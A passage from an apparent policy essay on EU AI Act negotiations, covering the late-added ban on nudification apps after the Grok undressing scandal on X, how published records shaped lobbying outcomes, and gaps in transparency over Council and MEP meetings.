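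The same law added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, and on AI-made child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it. Weeks later, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and in some cases children in photographs, which caused a public outcry in many countries. Parliament and the Council then added the ban during their negotiations.

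The timing strongly suggests that the scandal caused the ban. Researchers and victims had complained about such apps for years without getting one. As with the Take It Down Act in the United States, legislators had identifiable victims and a narrow remedy. Job applicants often never find out that a biased program rejected them, so rules to protect them are much easier to postpone.

### What a published record changed

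Publication helped most when an organised group was watching for a particular change. Critics noticed the self-assessment clause in time to get limits added to it. They also noticed that discrimination had been dropped from the code's compulsory list, but had less success getting it restored. In both cases they had a text to quote, which the Senate's critics lacked during the 2023 forums.

Publishing the discussions did much less to get loss of control into the Act. Experts and commenters discussed the risk openly in 2019, but it stayed in a footnote, and the Commission omitted it from its public questionnaire a year later. It entered the Act through a closed negotiation in 2023. ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit came in between, so a public consultation in 2023 would probably have covered it too. The sequence therefore does not show that private talks favour this risk.

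Public records are also scarcest where governments make some of their most important choices. The Commission has to answer freedom of information requests about its meetings, but individual MEPs do not. EU rules do not require Council diplomats to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and many countries have no register of their own that would record them. The public can read Meta's 134 pages of suggestions because Sweden released them, but has no comparable record of what French officials heard from Mistral.
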